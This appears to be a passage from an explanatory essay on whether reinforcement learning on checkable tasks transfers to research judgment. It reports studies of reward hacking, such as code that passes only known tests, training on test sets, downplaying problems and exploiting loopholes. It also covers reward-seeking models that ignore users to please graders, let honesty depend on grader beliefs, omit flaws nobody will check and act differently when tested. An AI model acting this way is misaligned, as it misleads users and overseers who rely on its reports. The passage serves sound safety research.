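In an early case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage improved its mathematics but lowered its score on user preference, which shows that open-ended skill does not improve automatically.

The TasteVal results are more encouraging. If labs aren't yet training directly for experimental judgment, as Jaffe and Sherburn suspect, the faster growth in the compute multiplier since December 2025 must come largely from other training. But every TasteVal task ends in a score, so the benchmark may reward skills similar to those RLVR already trains.

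The experiment with hidden metrics comes closer to open-ended work. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was eight times that of Opus 4.5 with the metric visible, and about nine and a half times with it hidden. This suggests the newer model hadn't only become better at raising a visible score, since its lead should then have shrunk when the score was hidden. The experiment had only four tasks, so the true ratios could be quite different. It also can't establish how much of the gain came from skill carried over from code and mathematics, rather than from better pretraining, a larger model or direct training on research tasks.

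### The exchange between Cotra and Narayanan

In an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because agents will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organizations. Cotra worried that companies might avoid most of this by training on simulated tasks and on their own internal use of AI. The two mostly agreed on what evidence would matter.

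| Evidence | Who thought it would matter | What has appeared since |
|---|---|---|
| A real-world skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, learned mostly in a laboratory | Narayanan called this the most convincing kind of experiment | Hard for outsiders to judge, because leading companies publish little about their training |
| Simulations good enough to replace real experience | Narayanan | Training on tiny invented tasks improved an agent's results in real Kaggle competitions |
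| An agent that is reliable at messy tasks, even if slow and expensive | Cotra suggested it, and Narayanan said it would be "super convincing" | OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026 |
| AI companies deferring to AI across many kinds of decision | Cotra suggested it, and Narayanan said it would substantially change his views | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, by the company's own measure, but people still set OpenAI's research priorities |

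The Kaggle result is the cleanest of these because the researchers controlled the training. But the invented tasks and the real competitions both had scores, so it shows carryover from small checkable tasks to larger checkable ones. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that agents now do more real work, but not how they learned to do it. Cotra foresaw this difficulty and pointed out that testing for carryover requires knowing what a model trained on.

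They disagreed more about what was missing. Narayanan saw a gap between capability and reliability, and doubted that more computing power alone would close it. Cotra thought one or two abilities might be holding back the rest, especially noticing and correcting one's own errors. If models reached human level at these abilities, reliability could improve in many areas at once, without large amounts of training data for each.

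Narayanan also treated understanding context as a separate problem. When asked to go first at rock-paper-scissors in a chat, models would announce a move, lose every time, and fail to identify the reason. OpenAI's o3-mini did identify that its opponent was choosing moves to beat it but still got the turn-taking wrong. Narayanan's intuition was that better reasoning wouldn't make up for a poor grasp of context. Research also involves unstated context, such as what a laboratory has already tried or why it wants an answer.

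Self-checking was still a problem 17 months later. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said that models slow research down where their judgment is worse or where they can't check themselves well enough. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a scenario in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark, but that skill never carries over to real work. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice.

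### Habits that nobody rewarded

Carryover can also spread habits that developers don't want. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a trait can become more common even though the grader ignores it. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In a small simulation, traits that tended to occur in high-quality attempts spread, and traits that tended to occur in poor ones became rarer, although only quality earned a reward.

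Suppose 40% of a model's answers sound confident. If 60% of the confident answers pass and 50% of the others do, one round of selection raises the share of confident answers to 44%. If the pass rates stay the same, ten rounds raise it to 80%. A confident tone may do little harm in an answer to a math problem, but it could mislead someone reading the results of an uncertain experiment.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's writing less varied. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the same conversation, reports Schulman as saying that trained models keep reusing the same themes and character names in fiction. A similar loss of variety would matter more in research ideas than in fiction.

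Some unwanted habits are strategies for scoring well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists writing code that works only for the known test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of task without being told to. In one of the four, the loophole involved the model evaluating itself.

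A model can learn how to cheat without becoming equally willing to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 kinds left out of the training. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

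### Models that work for the grader

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, and either can occur without the other. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking. In one example of the behavior, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader, ignores the user's request and answers 4.

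A single instruction of this kind is a poor test, because models can be suspicious of what they read in a prompt. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, papers and textbooks. They worked with two ways of writing the same Python code, a compact list comprehension and a longer loop:

1. One copy of the model learns that graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops.
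2. Another copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks.
4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of using comprehensions from the first's. They call the result the grader gap.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model told only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

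Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those others against each other, the gap stayed fairly close to zero. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

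The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, much more than the early version's did.

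The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. These checks make the measure fairly convincing, but the trend comes from a single training run.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the result in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. RLVR therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this test can detect. The amount or variety of training, or the size of the model, might explain the difference, but two cases aren't enough to tell which.

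### Why variety can spread good and bad habits

Varied training discourages memorized answers, but it may also favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts this effect when the amount of computing stays the same. The prediction comes from a mathematical framework the paper introduces for the training pressures that make traits more common.

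A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model trains in *N* environments. Each has its own trick, which the model initially tries with probability *q*. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, starts with a lower probability *p* but succeeds just as well everywhere. Training reinforces each trick in one environment and the general strategy in all of them. In a basic model of reinforcement learning, the general strategy wins if

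*N* > *q*/*p*.

If the tricks start at 1% and the general strategy at 0.01%, about 100 environments are enough. *Physics of RL* explores a similar pattern in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if training is more varied.

Checking for errors also works in many environments, so varied training could spread careful checking as well as the habit of trying to satisfy the grader. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes. If it accepts wrong work, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will outscore one that tries to be correct. Better graders on checkable tasks could therefore affect how a model behaves on tasks without a grader.

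### When nobody can check the result

When a grader is accurate, a model scores best by being right. But in much research, a reader has to rely on the model's account of an experiment that nobody will repeat. Suppose the experiment has a flaw that the reader would notice one time in five. A model whose goal is to inform the reader will report the flaw, but one whose goal is approval can leave it out, and four times in five the reader won't notice. Even a model trained only with perfect graders could leave out the flaw, because it might have learned to satisfy graders rather than to be right.

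Reward-seeking also makes judgment harder to measure, because every test has a grader. A model might interpret results carefully in a test but carelessly in work it expects nobody to grade. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no reward hacking in the official TasteVal submissions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5. That is a reason to trust TasteVal's scores more, and low cheating rates elsewhere show that developers can limit cheating on graded tasks, but neither result covers work that a model expects to go ungraded.

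Penalizing bad behavior may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could learn only that graders now punish the behavior, while its underlying aim stays the same. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that the method could also measure other tendencies that models hide when they notice a test. A laboratory could teach one copy of a model that graders reward striking conclusions and that its developers want cautious ones, teach another copy the reverse, and give both the same inconclusive data. If the copies drew different conclusions, the model's scientific judgment would depend on what it believed graders or developers wanted.
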